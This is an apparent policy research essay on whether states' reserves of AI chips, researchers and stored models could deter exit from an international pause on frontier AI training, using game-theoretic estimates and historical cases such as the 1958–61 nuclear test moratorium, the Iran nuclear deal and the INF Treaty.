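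Training code needs more care, because the hardware and software around it keep changing. Dorsey and Kafonek mention driver and networking changes at Runway that didn't work with certain software versions, even though the company uses its systems every day. Engineers returning to code that nobody had run for three years would probably find many such problems.

They would solve them faster if they had written the code. As with pits and Fogbank, some of the knowledge needed to restart production may exist only in people's heads. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. Scher expects that an agreement making their research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

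Having plenty of chips doesn't make up for losing these people, at least while humans lead the research. Abecassis and colleagues thought Meta had abundant compute and data but had struggled to reach the frontier by late 2025 partly because it had too few leading researchers. They were arguing for an international project that would recruit such people, so they had a reason to stress talent.

Stored models may change this. Unlike a stored warhead, a stored model can help build others like it by writing training code, proposing experiments and analyzing the results. Its skills also aren't lost when staff retire or change jobs, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A restart needs both experts and chips until models are good enough to replace the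 experts, after which, in Scher's words, "only compute is needed".

The more capable a state's models are when it stops, the more of the workforce it preserves this way. In Gan's model, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field makes research ten times as fast as AI that has only just automated software engineering for machine learning, given the same compute. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but it is plausible that more capable AI would speed up research more. Each side could restart much faster if the agreement came after models had learned to do most of the research than if it came earlier. But each copy of the model would need chips that then couldn't be used for training.

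### Research that an agreement would still allow

A state could also keep its researchers together by giving them permitted work. In Gan's model, both sides can continue safety research during a pause, and much of that work requires the same people and equipment as making AI more capable. Companies that still served customers would also need engineers who understood their models.

Some capability research could continue on very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 training improvements used in two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek. Researchers could have developed about half of these improvements with no more than eight H100s. Eight is half the number of H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, so inspectors would have trouble finding this research even though the draft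 would ban much of it.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total compute used, including for failures and later tests at full scale, was higher. The compute used to develop new improvements was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, a typical improvement would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's upper limit for a training run. Small permitted projects would then keep researchers in practice and produce some new ideas, but they couldn't be sure which ideas worked at full scale until the limits ended.

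Inspectors could ask companies to register their research plans, and could review their code and interview their staff. They would find it harder to judge why a company employed a large staff. A company might keep a safety team of 1,000 to do safety research, to be ready for a restart, or both.

### A worked example

Suppose state A has one AI company, the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025. When the limit takes effect in January 2028, the company stops frontier training and uses all its chips to serve customers. Two years later, state B announces that it is leaving the agreement, and A orders the company to take back half of those chips, about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

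The estimates below assume that the company's large clusters are still intact, that no seals or connection limits hinder a restart, and that its stored models can help with research but can't lead it. Only the estimate of the time to move chips is based on published evidence, which comes from much smaller companies.

| Step | Research staff retained | Research staff dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips from customers to training | 1 week, during the other steps | 1 week, during the other steps |
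| Bring back enough researchers | None | 6 months |
| Get the old training code working | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Run trials before the main training run | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| **Restart time** | **About 1 month** | **About 9 months** |

In the earlier timeline, B catches up with A on November 1, 2030, ten months after announcing its exit. A can wait until October 1 to decide to restart if it has kept its staff, but otherwise it must decide by February 1, a month after the announcement. If recruiting took a year instead of six months, A would be too late even if it began the day B announced its exit.

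The difference is greater if B secretly resumes training on May 1. If A has kept its staff in place, it has five months to discover this. Without them, A can't restart before B catches up, even if it finds out immediately.

If the company's stored model were good enough to replace the researchers who had left, A could skip the six months of recruiting and restart in about three months, perhaps less if the model also sped up the later steps. Gan's main example assumes that restarting takes no time. That is a fair approximation for a state that has kept everything, but not for one whose researchers have dispersed.

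Once training began on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, A would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A's customers would also notice, because the service would have lost half its chips.

### Bottlenecks and what would remain

Researchers, not chips, are the bottleneck in this example, and they are fairly cheap to keep. At an assumed $1 million each per year, 1,000 researchers would cost $1 billion a year, less than the rent lost by storing 100,000 H100s. A government that wanted to restart quickly would have good reason to pay for researchers first, and inspectors might never be able to show that it was paying them for that purpose.

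The bottleneck would be different elsewhere. A state with its chips in storage and no data centers would first need buildings and power. China could probably restart quickly but would soon run short of chips. If models became able to do the research themselves, the number of available chips would largely determine how fast any state could advance.

Some of these assets would survive almost any agreement. Researchers would remember much of what they knew, and published methods would stay public. Governments could hide copies of model weights, and small groups of chips would be hard to find. Even if states destroyed every large AI cluster, they would still have power stations, other data centers and factories for ordinary chips.

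Any agreement that allowed large AI services to continue would leave in place the chips that serve their customers. To remove that part of the reserve, governments would have to shut down or drastically shrink those services, and OpenAI's products alone have around one billion users.

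## The argument that a reserve deters exit

Being able to restart might help to hold an agreement together, because state B has less reason to leave if state A can soon follow. The argument has five premises:

1. B would leave to gain an advantage over A.
2. To gain that advantage, B has to stay ahead of A for some time.
3. A's reserve lets it restart before B has had that time.
4. B knows this.
5. A would in fact restart.

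If all five are true, B can only turn a pause into a race by leaving. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States could slow down for a while even without an agreement, since it "can speed up again" if China is about to overtake it. But that ability would protect the United States even if China didn't know about it, whereas deterrence also depends on what B wants and believes.

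### What B would gain and lose

Gan quantifies B's choice in the same paper that gives the catch-up times. In the scenario, two governments agree to pause and pay inspectors to look for secret training. Each then either complies or secretly advances. If only one advances and the inspectors find out in time, the other can restart or keep waiting.

Gan scores each outcome for a state by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, what the state would have if one were avoided, and what it spent. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the strategic benefits of advanced AI is worth 4. The two states share control equally if both pause or both race.

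| Outcome for one state | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If A can't respond, B does better by advancing whatever A does. B gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if A holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if A advances. The same is true for A, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by holding back. But if A can restart and does so in time, B gets only 1.0 by leaving, less than the 2.5 it would have had by staying.

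A reserve can deter B even if B isn't certain that A will respond. With a 32 percent chance that A responds in time, leaving gives B an average payoff of 2.5, the same as staying. In Gan's game, the 32 percent is the chance that inspectors catch a secret advance, but the arithmetic also fits an open exit, where only A's reaction is in doubt. At that threshold, though, a government that left anyway would avoid a timely response 68 percent of the time.

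The threshold depends on the payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, Gan's formulas would require a 50 percent chance of a response. Even a believable threat doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each government expects the other to race, each still does best by racing.

### Leaving for reasons other than advantage

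A government could have reasons to leave that have little to do with the other party. In Finke's scenario of an outsider with enough chips to compete, B would leave to keep up with the outsider. A might want to leave too, so its readiness to restart would hardly discourage B. B might also leave because it fears that A is about to, and A's reserve would add to that fear.

Domestic politics may also lead a country to leave. The research organization Forethought points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that presidents change and that public support for a pause may wane. A new government might think AI less dangerous than the last one did, or owe its election to people who want the industry to grow again. A member of the Plan A team reports in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* that a co-author puts the chance of an international slowdown collapsing or seriously degrading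 within ten years at about 50 percent. That is one person's judgment and covers every cause of failure, but it suggests that even people who favor such a deal don't expect self-interest alone to preserve it.

A reserve still makes leaving less attractive to a government with domestic motives. In Gan's example, if B leaves and A responds, B ends up 1.5 worse off, the difference between its payoffs from a pause and a race. B would leave only if the domestic benefits exceeded that loss. If A couldn't respond, B would gain 0.7 by leaving even without any domestic benefit. So a reserve could stop a government that was mildly tempted to leave, though probably not one that had won office by promising to do so.

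A's threat to restart does not deter B at all if B prefers a race to a pause. Of the 1.5 that B loses in a race, 0.9 comes from the greater risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development. A government that no longer believed in the danger would count only the 0.6. If it also expected to earn more than 0.6 from new models, income that Gan's payoffs do not separately include, it would prefer the race.

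### What a lead would be worth

A party that thinks a lead of a few weeks is enough, perhaps to disable A's data centers, won't be deterred from leaving if A needs a month to restart.

Overtaking A might also do B little good. Gan tests a case in which B advances from the first day of a three-year pause and A waits until the pause ends. B passes A's frozen models after a year, but A is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It does so at month 39.6, less than four months after it restarts. A has spent the three years installing chips. B can't learn from A's discoveries once it is ahead, and its own research runs at 13 percent of A's full speed at the same capability and date.

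If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, B gains nothing by leaving in this example, even when A is very slow to react. Having plenty of chips would then matter more to A than restarting quickly. Gan's game instead assumes that being ahead is valuable in itself, for example because B could use its lead before either side finishes. Gan acknowledges that the technical side of the model does not establish this.

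A's comeback also depends on B being very weak. B does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of A's compute would support. By comparison, Epoch AI's ownership figures for the end of 2025 imply that Chinese companies had about 7 percent as much compute as the five leading American owners.

### Why A's time runs out

If a lead does matter, A has to restart before B catches up. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. In Gan's model, 81 percent of B's initial progress comes from this kind of borrowing. Borrowing closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks, and B has to close the last part mostly through its own research.

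The last stretch gets faster as the pause goes on, because compute quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of B's own research in Gan's model. If B starts after two years, it faces the same gap as on the first day but does its own research four times as fast. Borrowing doesn't speed up, so the total catch-up time falls less steeply, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

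For secret advances, Gan uses this shrinking window to derive an end date for the agreement. Inspectors need a 32 percent chance of finding B's program before B catches up. At the start, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to uncover the program is enough. Later, inspectors have less time, so they have to look harder and spend more.

Suppose that monitoring finds a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring costs each government 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The most they will buy is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, and the shortest window in which that is enough is:

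0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. B's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months when the pause is 18.9 months old. After that, the monitoring needed to deter B costs more than either government gains from the pause.

This end date assumes that A restarts the moment it learns of B's advance. If restarting takes one month, the agreement ends earlier, at month 14.8, and if it takes two, at month 10.9. By the same formula, the four-month restart in the earlier timeline would end the agreement within its first six months. A state that needed nine months to restart because its researchers had dispersed couldn't support an agreement at all. A reserve helps here because a faster restart lets the pause last longer.

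The cost of monitoring matters at least as much. Halving it extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan also assumes that B would always have 12 months to answer a secret advance by A. In a variant where that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement ends at month 12.4. If B had as much compute as A but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. Month 18.9 is best read as an illustration of how the clock works, because a modest change to any of these inputs moves it by months.

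### Timing an open exit

Nobody needs inspectors to discover an open exit, so the 6.89-month threshold doesn't apply to one. A only has to make up its mind and restart before B draws level:

decision delay + restart time < catch-up time

The table below applies this condition to Gan's three catch-up times. This calculation is new, as Gan's own results cover only secret advances. Time is counted from the day B resumes training, which it does without notice. The restart times come from the worked example, where a company needs one month if it kept its researchers and nine if it lost them.

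| A's total delay | How it might arise | B leaves at the start (12 months to catch up) | B leaves after one year (8.61 months) | B leaves after two years (5.74 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | One month to restart, immediate decision | 11.0 months to spare | 7.6 months to spare | 4.7 months to spare |
| 4 months | One month to restart, three to decide | 8.0 months to spare | 4.6 months to spare | 1.7 months to spare |
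| 7 months | Four months to restart, three to decide | 5.0 months to spare | 1.6 months to spare | 1.3 months late |
| 12 months | Nine months to restart, three to decide | Nothing to spare | 3.4 months late | 6.3 months late |

A state that has kept its researchers can spend three months deciding and still respond in time two years into the pause. If its researchers have dispersed, three months of deciding uses up all the time it has, even on the first day of the pause. A state with a total delay of seven months can respond in time for about the first year and a half. With a delay of four months, it can do so until roughly month 33, if we extend Gan's curve a little.

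These margins shrink if B is stronger than Gan's main example assumes. Gan also tests a follower whose own research equals what A could do with about 7 percent of its compute, which is close to the ratio in Epoch AI's ownership figures. That follower needs 9.1 months at the start, 5.91 after one year and 3.55 after two, so by then even a four-month delay would be too long.

A notice period gives A more time if B respects it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months, three times what Finke recommends. If B gave a year's notice on the first day of the pause, B would draw level in month 20.6 instead of month 12. A gains less than a full year because B's chips keep accumulating in the meantime. But A is also bound by the agreement, and could lose some of that time if it had to give a year's notice of its own. Negotiators could avoid this by releasing the remaining party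 on the day the other leaves.

Forethought expects governments to have much less time to respond to an exit late in a long agreement. Plan A would let the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimates, Forethought calculates that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take a couple of weeks in 2033 or as little as a day in 2040, so a government that deliberated for a few days could act too late.

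Gan and Forethought assume fairly similar growth in chips over the first three years, but they disagree more about how much those chips speed up research. Ten times the compute speeds it up about threefold in Gan's model and about fivefold in the estimates Forethought uses. Gan also measures how long a weak follower takes to catch up with a rival whose progress is frozen, while Forethought measures how long a run to superintelligence would take. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to an exit in the first two or three years of a pause between unequal powers. After a decade of building chips, there would be no time for three months of deliberation, and perhaps not even for a one-month restart.

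### What B can tell about A's reserve

B can see roughly how much computing capacity A has, but it can't easily tell whether A's researchers could resume frontier training within weeks. If B wrongly thinks they have dispersed, it may leave the agreement even though A is ready. A would want to look ready whether or not it was, so B might not believe A's assurances. A could try to show it was ready with a rehearsal, but that could look like a violation.

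B's uncertainty can also work in A's favor, as it sometimes does with nuclear weapons. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) studies countries such as Brazil, Germany and Japan, which could build nuclear weapons but haven't. The book's statistical and case evidence indicates that this latent capability strengthens deterrence but also triggers conflict and arms races. A chapter called *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways the capability can deter. A country can threaten to build the weapon (proliferation), threaten to retaliate once it has built one (delayed attack), or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one (doubt).

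An AI reserve works mostly like a threat to build, though B's uncertainty also helps deter exit. At Gan's payoffs, B is deterred if it thinks A has a better than roughly one-in-three chance of restarting in time, even without proof. B's ignorance is therefore less of a problem than it first seems, unless its leaders tend to assume that their rivals are weak and slow.

### Whether A would restart

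In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what governments would do once they had caught a state breaking an arms control agreement. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) described this as the fundamental question about compliance. If B leaves openly, A doesn't have to detect a violation, but it still has to respond.

In Gan's model, A restarts if racing is better for it than waiting. Restarting would win A back half the control over advanced AI, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. A would also lose 0.8, with 0.6 from extra spending and 0.2 from extra risk to its survival. The gain is larger than the loss, so B should expect A to restart.

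A would no longer want to restart if it thought a race was much more dangerous. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threshold is about a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. At 80 percent, the control that A won back would be worth only 0.4, less than the extra spending alone. A government that signed such an agreement could plausibly believe in risks this high, and Gan's own simulation gives 80 percent for a race that begins on the first day of the pause. At that level of risk, A would rather let B go ahead alone, so no amount of monitoring can deter B. A's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race easier to survive.

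If the technology is less dangerous, the threat is credible from the first day. But both governments then gain less from the pause, so B loses less by ending it.

This weakens one reply to doubts about A's resolve. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That is plausible for sanctions or military force, which might stop B. But a restart would add a second dangerous program without stopping B, so the leaders who most wanted the agreement may be the most reluctant to order it.

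Most other pressures would push A toward restarting. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy both sides' data centers, because the economic loss would be certain and immediate. It fears that they would race instead. Restarting would take some computing capacity away from customers, but AI companies would probably welcome it. Restarting may well be the easiest response for a government, unless its leaders expect the race to end in disaster.

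A restart is easy to carry out, but it is a weak punishment. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. A restart is of the first kind, because it takes away B's lead but leaves B no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Here B loses only the pause, which is a serious loss for a government that still values it. If B has come to see the pause as a burden, A would have to add sanctions or some other penalty.

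A could make its response more certain by deciding on it in advance. Forethought suggests that states could let AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. A milder option would be a law that funds a restart and orders work to begin as soon as B's withdrawal takes effect. That would save the three months of deliberation in the table, and B couldn't count on A's leaders losing their nerve. But A would also commit itself to a race before it knew why B was leaving. If B only wanted to keep up with a country outside the agreement, A and B might do better to negotiate new limits.

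## What past exits show about readiness

Governments have sometimes kept the means to resume an activity that an agreement limited, and their rivals have sometimes left the agreement anyway. The four cases below involve nuclear tests, uranium enrichment and missiles. For each, we ask what one side kept ready, whether this stopped the other from leaving, and how quickly it let the first side respond.

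| Limit | What one side kept ready | Did the other side leave? | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The US kept test staff and tunnels in Nevada, but gave up its Pacific test organization | Yes, the Soviet Union in 1961 | 2 weeks underground, almost 8 months in the atmosphere |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, from 1963 | The US kept aircraft, bases and crews for atmospheric tests until the 1970s | No | No answer needed (2 months was the standard in 1965) |
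| Iran nuclear deal, from 2015 | Iran kept centrifuges that could soon enrich uranium to 20 percent | Yes, the US in 2018 | Iran said 5 days, but waited almost 32 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | The US had sea-launched missiles and studied ground-launched ones | No, but the US accused Russia of cheating and left | 16 days from the treaty's end to a flight test |

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

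In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The United States conducted its last test before the pause on October 30, and the Soviet Union conducted its last on November 3. Neither country had signed a treaty, but both refrained from testing for almost three years. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced by radio that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest man-made explosion in history.

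*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985) describes how the United States responded. Ogle ran the test division at Los Alamos and interviewed more than 70 people for the book. After Ogle's death, four colleagues finished it and added an epilogue on its lessons. They had spent their careers in nuclear testing and wanted the country to stay ready for it, which may have influenced how they describe the costs of being unprepared.

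The United States had two nuclear test programs to keep ready, and it treated them differently. Large atmospheric tests took place in the Pacific and required ships, aircraft, island bases and a military task force. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided it no longer needed to be able to resume these tests within twelve months. It disbanded the task force on June 30, 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

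Underground testing in Nevada did better, partly by luck. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then developed and tested American nuclear weapons, was also using the site to work on nuclear rocket engines and to research how to detect secret explosions. These projects kept contractors employed and paid for tunnels that could also hold a weapons test. The laboratories found other work for most of their experienced test staff. By August 1961 Nevada had eight or ten places where the AEC could set off a full-sized bomb.

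Readiness fell sharply at first, as staff moved to other work, and then recovered. According to the epilogue, the United States was better prepared in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier, because of the other projects rather than contingency planning.

Officials could have prepared more, but they were still negotiating in Geneva and didn't want to look as if they were about to leave. In May 1961 a senior AEC official warned that any disclosure might suggest that the United States wasn't negotiating in good faith. The AEC charged its tunnel work to the detection program and put off drilling new vertical shafts, which would have been hard to hide. It also put off buying the cable that carries measurements away from an explosion. Suppliers promised delivery in one to three months, but recent orders had arrived up to four months late.

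After the Soviet announcement, the AEC dropped the secrecy and told its laboratories to aim for a test in two weeks. On September 5, President Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. "We couldn't possibly sit back and do nothing at all," he told advisers that day. The first test followed on September 15.

This was a very fast restart, but the test was mainly a political signal. The AEC had told the laboratories that keeping to the test date mattered more than what they learned from the explosion. Its general manager warned that a quick test would use up scarce cable and delay later tests. The AEC had also spent most of its construction money on tunnels, although vertical shafts would have been more useful for developing weapons. Once testing resumed, explosions contaminated the tunnels so badly that the AEC expected to run only a few large tests a year in each complex.

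Atmospheric tests took much longer. The first was near Christmas Island on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy caused some of that delay because he disliked atmospheric testing and didn't order preparations until the fall of 1961. In early October, officials thought they could carry out a token series within weeks or months by dropping a few bombs from aircraft. Opening a Pacific site for a longer, more useful program to test new designs would take at least six months.

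The high-altitude tests, which the military wanted partly to learn about missile defense, were the most difficult. In June 1962 controllers lost track of a missile and destroyed its warhead in flight. The next missile broke up about a minute after launch and dropped debris on the launch island. One of the planned explosions, Bluegill, succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in late October, almost 14 months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

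American readiness didn't prevent the Soviet exit. Soviet leaders seem to have expected the United States to respond, since their announcement described it as ready to test underground and waiting for an excuse. Khrushchev had told an American envoy in July that Soviet scientists were pressing for tests and that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure.

But the United States wasn't ready for the kind of testing in which the Soviet Union had the most to gain. The Soviet series was over by early November, long before the first American atmospheric test. The third of the five premises behind the deterrence argument therefore failed, because the United States could not respond in time. We don't know whether Khrushchev would have held back if the United States had been able to start a full atmospheric program in September.

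### Staying ready after the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, remembered the scramble of 1961 and made their support conditional on four safeguards. The United States would keep testing underground, maintain strong laboratories and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. It would also stay ready to resume the tests that the treaty banned, a commitment known as Safeguard C. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records a senator citing the president's assurance on this point during the Senate debate.

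Safeguard C was a hedge in the sense used here. Under its wording in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), the government would maintain what it needed to start atmospheric tests "promptly" if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty.

The United States took this seriously for a few years. The Air Force set aside bombers to drop test weapons, planes to collect radioactive samples, and several large jets equipped as flying laboratories. The AEC and the military kept up bases in Hawaii and on Johnston Atoll, and laboratory staff took part in realistic exercises. By 1965 the United States could begin a program of airdropped tests, along with some missile launches, two months after an order.

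The program was expensive, and in October 1969 the AEC and the Defense Department agreed to cut it and accept a slower response. They ended the joint exercises and reduced contractor support by about half. They also stopped maintaining the stock of rockets used for sampling, and lent buildings to other agencies on condition that they could reclaim them. They gave up much of the construction equipment, so a restart would have begun with finding replacements. Planners expected to need five to six months, instead of two, to prepare the first tests of new devices, and 12 to 14 months to prepare high-altitude tests of a missile-defense warhead.

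According to the epilogue to Ogle's book, the program had expired for practical purposes by 1975. The Air Force had withdrawn its support, and President Ford had removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard's wording. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in July 1977 that support for Safeguard C was adequate, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Both judgments could be right, because a country that no longer promises to act promptly can meet its commitment with much less support.

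The Soviet Union never left the treaty, even after American readiness had decayed, so the treaty's survival is not clear evidence that Safeguard C worked. Soviet leaders may not have noticed the decline, or may have had little interest in leaving because they could go on developing weapons underground. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. If so, the treaty would probably have survived without the safeguard.

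The history is more informative about how reserves decay. According to its epilogue, as a return to atmospheric testing came to seem less likely, even strong supporters of the safeguards turned to more urgent matters. A reserve kept in case a rival leaves is hardest to fund when the agreement is working well. The history recommends keeping people and equipment busy with closely related work that is useful in its own right, as the Nevada projects had done before 1961. An AI company that kept its chips serving customers would be following this advice, while a team of researchers paid only to wait for a restart would be more like Safeguard C.

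The United States stopped underground testing in 1992, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) must still maintain "readiness to conduct an underground nuclear explosive test", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* gives the official standard as 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision, a range that President Clinton established. That allows much more time than the standard for atmospheric tests did in the 1960s. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reports that a simple test would take six to ten months.

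President Trump called for new nuclear tests in October 2025. In March 2026, a State Department official told Congress that China and Russia had gained an advantage from secret testing, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the United States was preparing to resume underground tests. But in May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no need for explosive tests (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). Even a simple test would take many times as long to prepare as the one in September 1961.

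### Iran's threat to resume enrichment

The Iran case comes closest to a public test of whether reserve capacity deters a rival from leaving an agreement, because Iranian officials said openly what they could rebuild and how fast. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, enough for power reactors, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by the time uranium is at 20 percent.

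In August 2017 President Trump was threatening to leave the deal. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear program, said Iran could be enriching uranium to 20 percent within five days if the United States left. Majidyar (2017), in *Top Iranian Nuclear Official*, quotes Salehi as adding, "This is not an empty threat." President Rouhani claimed that within "an hour and a day" Iran could return to a more advanced level than before the negotiations, according to Hayden (2017), in *Iran warns it could have enriched uranium within five days*.

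Salehi also said that Iran had 5,060 centrifuges running at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. At Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, the deal had ended enrichment but left about a thousand machines in place. Iran could have 320 of these ready within four days and more within a week or two, according to the Middle East Institute's *Iran*. Salehi pointed out that Iran had insisted on keeping Fordow when the other side wanted it closed.

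The United States left anyway, on May 8, 2018. Iran then rebuilt its program gradually:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2018 | The United States announces its exit and the return of sanctions |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limit on its uranium stockpile, then the 3.67 percent limit on enrichment |
| November 2019 | Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow |
| January 4, 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20 percent at Fordow |
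| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60 percent at Natanz |

Salehi's technical claim was about right. Iran told international inspectors on December 31, 2020, that it intended to enrich to 20 percent, and it started four days later. But nearly all of the delay was in deciding to restart. Iran had waited almost 32 months to give the order. For the first year it stayed within the limits, hoping that European governments would make up for some of the lost trade. It moved to 20 percent only after its parliament passed a law requiring it.

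American officials had some reason to doubt that Iran would act quickly. The Times of Israel's *'We are able to resume 20%-enrichment in at most five days'* noted at the time that Iranian leaders were threatening to enrich while making clear they wanted to keep the deal. Carrying out the threat would have driven away the Europeans whose help Iran needed.

Iran's threat also worked differently from the one an AI reserve would support. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a rival's move fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the rival. State A's reserve is mainly a threat of denial, because a restart would take away B's lead. But the United States left the Iran deal to restore sanctions and press for stricter terms, not to enrich uranium, and Iranian centrifuges couldn't stop it from doing so. Iran could only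 threaten to punish it for leaving.

Iran's reserve may have encouraged the US exit. When Trump announced it, he complained that the deal let Iran keep enriching uranium and, over time, reach the brink of a nuclear weapon. Salehi had presented the reserve machines as insurance, but critics in Washington saw them as evidence that the deal was too weak.

This case is therefore evidence against the broad claim that a credible ability to rebuild keeps a rival in an agreement. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a reserve deters a rival that would leave to win a race.

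### Missile research before the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It prohibited producing and flight-testing such missiles, but not early research on them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In 2017 the Pentagon began its own research on ground-launched missiles, staying within the treaty. The Trump administration presented this as a way to press Russia to comply again.

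Russia didn't give up the disputed missile. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in March Pentagon officials said they would test a missile once the treaty ended, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*. The treaty ended on August 2, and on August 18 the Pentagon launched a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, that hit a target more than 500 kilometers away.

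The test came so soon because the Pentagon already had most of what it needed. The missile was a Tomahawk, which the Navy had fired from ships and submarines for decades, and the launcher was also a naval type, as Dahlgren (2019) explained in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*. The treaty had never covered missiles launched at sea, so most of the American reserve was an ordinary, permitted military program, much like AI chips that serve customers.

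The United States carried out a flight test long before its soldiers had a weapon they could use. As in 1961, a government could make a demonstration much sooner than it could restore the full capability. The Pentagon said the test data would inform its development of future missiles, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). Defense Secretary Mark Esper had said on the day the treaty ended that the research was still in its early stages because the United States had obeyed the limits. The Army received its first battery of ground launchers able to fire Tomahawks in December 2022, more than three years after the test.

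The case is an awkward test of deterrence because Russia was accused of cheating but the United States was the one that left. American research did not bring Russia back into compliance, perhaps because the program had just begun and posed too small a threat. The clearest effect of the research was to help the United States move quickly after it left.

### Research on nuclear latency

Political scientists have many more cases to study on what latent nuclear capability, or nuclear latency, does for a country. Fuhrmann compiled a database of countries that built, between 1939 and 2012, facilities able to make bomb material. These countries far outnumber those that built the bomb.

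Simply comparing countries with and without latency would be misleading. Governments often start nuclear programs because they feel threatened, so latent countries might get into more conflicts even if latency protected them. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, tries to avoid this problem by examining what changes when a country first becomes latent, using methods designed to separate cause from coincidence. The chapter covers deadly military disputes, international crises, the foreign policy preferences of other governments, and the stationing of American troops.

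The benefits that Fuhrmann finds go mainly to countries that show restraint, which are more likely to get favorable policies from their rivals. Countries that pursue weapons tend to face entrenched opposition and sometimes the risk of a preventive attack. Iran suffered such an attack in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities. By then Iran had gone far beyond the reserve that Salehi described.

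Fuhrmann's theory helps explain why restraint matters. For a threat to work, the rival must believe both that the threat is real and that it won't suffer the threatened harm if it behaves. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, made both the threat and the promise when he said that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace.

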